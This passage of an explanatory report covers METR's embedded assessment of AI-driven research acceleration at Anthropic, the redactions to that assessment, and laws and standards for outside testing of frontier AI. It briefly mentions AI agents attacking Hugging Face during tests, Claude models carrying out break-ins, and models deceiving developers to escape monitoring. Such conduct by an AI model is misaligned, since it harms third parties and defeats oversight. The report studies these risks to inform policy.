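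The benchmark data alone therefore can't show whether the factor is above or below two, because they are consistent with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR's conclusion of "about twice" also depended on evidence it could not publish.

METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's factor would be too high for the policy's purposes if Anthropic was unusually slow in part of that period, and too low if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025.

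### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If AI accounted for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, again below two. Whether that meets the policy's second condition depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly attributable".

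The interviews suggested how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more ideas. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

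Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report, explains how a twelvefold increase in personal speed could be consistent with a twofold increase in progress. Effective compute grows through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of growth a year. To double total growth from 2 to 4 while computing power still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for how much faster algorithms must improve.

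Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, their labour and their computing power for experiments are equally important:

pace of algorithmic progress = k × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Here k is a constant. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the increase needed by October at roughly tenfold, close to the 12 that staff reported.

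The match depends on how important the model assumes labour to be. With an exponent of one third instead of the square root's one half, the same reasoning would require between 8 and 27 times as much labour. The model shows that the poll and METR's estimate can be consistent, but it provides little independent support for either.

### The redactions and the reasons for them

Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive.

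This argument is strong for some of the evidence. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further and found none, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis. A competitor could use such an analysis to decide where to spend its money.

But the same analysis would also help outsiders judge how much time they have. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". In October 2025 it had said that the redactions in that year's report struck a reasonable balance. Anthropic's motive had not changed much since then, but the public was losing far more. Two redactions in the 2025 report affected METR's assessment, but METR had enough other evidence to explain its view. In 2026 the redacted material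 included the main reasons for its view.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. Mowshowitz also read METR as implying that it had a stronger case, of which it was allowed to publish only the benchmark analysis. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

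Anthropic could let more outsiders read the full text without publishing it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. A second team with the same access as METR could at least have told readers whether it interpreted the evidence the same way.

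### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's public position moved quickly that autumn. In August it said the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Opus 5.5. In the first week of November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment appeared the same week, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

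On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Anthropic reached the conclusion that METR's findings had pointed to, but did not accept that it should have done so in July.

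The announcement does not prove that METR was right about July, because Anthropic may have learned more in the three months after its risk report, as newer models arrived and METR asked questions. But the policy's wording makes the August statement look worse in retrospect. Anthropic had put its acceleration just below two and expected its models to keep improving its research, so it had reason to expect that it would soon pass two.

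### What a reader can check

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers see which conclusions depend on hidden material.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The method, the range of estimates and the scores of public models | Anthropic's scores for models it has not released |
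| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's rough estimate and some remarks by staff | The main evidence about causes |
| No bottleneck is stopping further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis |
| Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July | The definition of the threshold, and the figure of 1.97 | The private data behind that figure |

Mowshowitz writes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely, but outsiders, including METR, cannot test them. METR could ask staff about a score that looked wrong, but it could not rerun the benchmark.

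Readers who can't see the evidence behind a verdict can still look for signs of bias in it. METR depends on Anthropic for access, which would give it more reason to agree with the August report than to dispute it. Its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential data are more persuasive than people whose suspicions it confirms, though they can still all misread the same data.

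News coverage removed more of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the limit to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. METR's report gives the range, but not most of the reasons it settled on two.

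If Anthropic releases a model that METR knew only from its scores, outsiders can run the public benchmarks on it to confirm how fast the scores had risen. They would still need Anthropic's internal records to work out how much of the increase was due to AI.

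## Laws and standards that would set the terms of testing

METR works inside Anthropic on terms that Anthropic granted voluntarily and can decline to renew. A law could require companies to give testers access, and could take away their choice of tester or their control of the report. How far each rule goes depends on who must undergo testing, who picks and pays the tester, what access the tester is guaranteed, who controls publication, and what protects the tester from retaliation.

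### The European Union's powers and its code

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but doesn't require them to use outside testers. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which prevents the developer from picking lenient ones. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

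These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require anyone to publish what the Commission's experts find.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives outside testers a larger role. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

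The code exempts a developer from outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must treat the lack of an outside test as adding to the uncertainty about the risk. The second exception is sensible while testers are scarce, but a developer could also fail to attract applicants because it offered poor terms.

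After release, signatories must generally give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public, and must follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

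These clauses come closer than any of the American laws to the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024, because they cover account closures as well as lawsuits. But they protect only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so a sociologist who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account would still not be covered.

### Whether the EU's powers reach unreleased models

The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models both happened during the developers' own tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

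The lawyers have a strong case where a model has not been released. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June. If Sol was on the EU market, the exemption would protect OpenAI less well for those agents. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

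The Commission has a better argument under the Act's rules on risk. Developers of the most powerful models must manage risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale. This duty applies to models on the market, but a developer may use the same containment and monitoring for released and unreleased models. The Commission could therefore investigate that containment and monitoring without first showing it has power over the unreleased model.

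The Commission would find it much harder to demand the research model itself for testing. If the exemption holds, the Commission's experts can examine a model only after the company decides to sell it. By then, the company's own staff may have used it for months.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed America's first law requiring outside audits of leading AI developers on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for such companies but did not require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois law requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year. This is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The computing threshold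 does not account for a model's abilities, so a dangerous model trained with less computation would fall outside it.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the safety documents it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

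The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which is different from testing a model. Suppose Corvid, the invented developer, publishes a safety framework promising to test every model's hacking ability before staff use it widely. Tern, its auditor, finds that Corvid tested only 9 of 12 models. Tern must report this if it is a material deviation. But if Corvid had promised less, Tern might have had nothing to report about the same 12 models. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds.

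Corvid would have to publish Tern's report within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Illinois officials would receive the redacted copy, and the law lets them request access to the report only "with redactions".

METR's contract with Anthropic is stronger than the Illinois law on one point, because it lets METR tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. The law gives auditors no such right and allows developers to bind them to confidentiality. But it forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, which should deter Corvid from summarising a bad audit as a good one.

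The law bans retaliation against a developer's own employees who work on serious safety risks, but not against outside auditors. Corvid could also replace Tern the following year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company with only $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

Illinois, however, goes further than the EU on unreleased models. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, whether or not the model has been released. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state regular summaries.

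A repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR's evidence on deception in the Hugging Face attack was mixed, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack.

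### Approved testers whom nobody has to use

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a process for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage an IVO to develop or operate AI in California. The office of state senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

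An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. It can lose its designation over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each year it must report to the state on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any model. A developer's main incentive to hire an IVO is probably legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

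The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an academic who measures a chatbot's errors would not normally have to register. Auditors must give the audited company a report that lists any gaps in the evidence or access they received, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

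An early version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, though it also bars people from auditing work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. The law's retaliation clause protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's misconduct, but it doesn't protect an auditor whose client retaliates over a bad report.

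Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Once auditors are designated or registered, legislators could name them in such a requirement. Until legislators pass one, a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can ignore both laws.

Connecticut will run a voluntary pilot from October 2027 to March 2031, with up to five approved verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University quoted by Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, described the model as one in which government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts check them. The division is less clear in the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026). Each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets, and a state commissioner decides whether to approve the verifier.

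If one approved verifier accepts a model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and another accepts one that does so once in 1,000, a developer has a reason to choose the second. The commissioner can prevent this by rejecting weak standards, and can remove a verifier if serious flaws in its method lead to harm from a model it approved.

Developers in the pilot can use their verification as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage within its scope. They lose that benefit if they behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored its corrections. They cannot use the evidence against the state's attorney general, so a lenient verifier would not protect them from official enforcement.

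### Proposals in Congress and the White House accord

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring outside tests. That month, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER bill would have required very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by independent verification organizations licensed through the Commerce Department (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Transformer reported that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Testers could still describe a danger, but they would have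 no binding federal standard to judge it by.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That would address the problem with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before the UK institute could check whether its repaired safeguards worked. The SAFE AI bill, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, like the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, it would have little effect until mid-2028.

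Kalkar and colleagues report that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have made licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would have stopped developers from suing over a harsh report, but also victims from suing an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

Anthropic and other companies also made a voluntary pledge in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a pledge worded this way by hiring a tester of its choice for one week under an NDA.

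### Proposed standards for testers' contracts

Researchers have tried to define what makes an outside test credible, whether or not a law requires one. In 2025 Stosz and colleagues proposed minimum operating conditions covering testers' independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues cite that work as evidence that developers set very short deadlines and withhold information about how they build their models. Kalkar and colleagues see growing agreement on such conditions but little on which institutions should enforce them.

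*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a general baseline for leading developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Reporting the level would let readers distinguish a week of interviews from a year of inspection, which they can't do when told only that a company was "audited".

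*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose lead author also helped to propose the three access levels for model tests, is the most specific about contracts. Charnock and colleagues recommend these terms:

- Evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company must give a reason for refusing any further request.
- They work continuously, and investigate further after serious incidents or important changes.
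- They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company may redact narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.
- A named senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. In time, the worst would go to a government body.
- The company publishes which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for doing so.

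Anthropic's contract with METR already meets some of these terms, but it lets Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the paper recommends. The escalation procedure would fill another gap by giving an evaluator who finds an urgent danger someone to notify, so they would not have to choose between an informal warning and a public report.

### The objection that these rules suit the developers

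Kalkar and colleagues argue that the emerging system looks independent but lets developers decide which questions are asked. When evaluators work inside a company, its priorities shape what they examine and what counts as evidence. Lawmakers reinforce this by concentrating on catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

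The AI failures most people encounter, such as a wrong voting deadline or a misreported court ruling, would not trigger an audit under the Illinois law, however many people they affected. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to test particular uses of AI as well as models. The same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

They are right about the gap in coverage, though their organisations have an interest in filling it. Two of the four authors belong to Humane Intelligence, the testing organisation that worked with NIST on its unpublished exercise. Their criticism of embedding is less convincing for risks inside the developer. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because a METR staff member attacked it from inside the company, and a study of job applicants could not have found them. A law could require both kinds of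 testing, since they cover different risks.

The proposals would also take some control away from developers. The evaluator would write down in advance what evidence it needed, an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make binding decisions on disputes. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company could not get a clean report by withholding records. Developers would also have to help evaluators who test their customers' systems. In Michigan, the state unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for its data and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records.

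Kalkar and colleagues, however, would make less public than Charnock and colleagues would. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Bodies settling a dispute would see the parts relevant to it, and developers and their business customers would each get the findings about their own systems. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous trends across many tests. The public would get only a statement of each test's scope, result and limits. That might be enough if the oversight body were strong, but the public would have little evidence to challenge a weak one.

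### Objections to compulsory testing

Auditing methods may be too immature to put into law. When California legislators considered an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the state's Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because auditing had no objective standards, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a registry of auditors would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

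Bennett's objection is strongest when an auditor must judge whether a model might escape control, because experts disagree about what would count as evidence. It is much weaker against the Illinois audit, in which the auditor mostly checks whether a company did what it promised. Legislators could start with such factual checks and require more as methods improve.

A shortage of testers is a more practical problem. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Two such studies a year at each of ten developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or 12 people working all year, which is half of METR's technical staff. Each study would cover only one question, and audits covering five questions of that size would take 60 people. Illinois gave the market 18 months to prepare, and large firms such as Accenture are already entering it, but new staff will not have METR's experience.

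Developers also worry about leaks, and METR's two security incidents show why. The Illinois law addresses this by letting developers keep documents on their own premises. Charnock and colleagues propose background checks and supervision for evaluators, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues propose revoking the licences of careless evaluators. These measures cannot remove the risk of leaks, but they make that risk a weak reason for refusing all access.

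The hardest objection to answer is capture, the tendency of inspectors to serve the companies they inspect. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" because qualified evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, careers and ideas about risk. A legal duty could make capture worse by guaranteeing income to evaluators whom developers like. Rules against conditional fees do not help much when the developer can hire someone else next year.

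Separating payment from the selection of evaluators would help more. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund that would pay evaluators and keep a reserve for second opinions on disputed findings. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, would not depend on a developer's fees, although the New York Fed's supervisors deferred to banks anyway. A fund would also need an administrator, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby over the appointment.

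### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must undergo testing | Who picks and pays the tester | Guaranteed access | Who controls publication | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of general-purpose models, if the Commission decides to evaluate one; unreleased models disputed | The Commission picks | The model, including source code | The Commission, with no duty to publish | The developer cannot dismiss the Commission's experts |
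| EU code, voluntary | Signatories' most powerful models, with exceptions | The developer picks; access after release is free | Adequate access; after release, also chain of thought and a version with few safeguards | Evaluators after release, with a delay of normally up to 30 business days | No legal or technical retaliation against accepted evaluators who follow the rules |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer picks and pays | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted | The developer must publish but may redact | None for auditors |
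| California SB 813, process due by 2028 | Nobody | The client picks and may pay | None | No duty to publish findings | None |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody; auditors must register | The client picks and may pay | None, but the auditor must record gaps | The report goes to the client | Only for the auditor's own employees |
| Connecticut pilot, from October 2027 | Nobody; developers may opt in | The developer picks from up to five verifiers | Depends on the verifier's programme | Verifiers report to the attorney general; participation must be transparent to the public | None described in the official analysis |
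| FRONTIER bill, July version | Very large developers, twice a year | Licensed IVOs; payment not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MONITOR bill | Developers of advanced models, before release | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI draft | AI companies, with evaluators on site | The government | A place inside the company | Not reported | Evaluators work for the government |
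| Terms proposed by Charnock and colleagues | Developers that agree | Left to the contract | The same as employees doing similar work | The evaluator, subject to narrow redactions | Legal protections agreed in advance |
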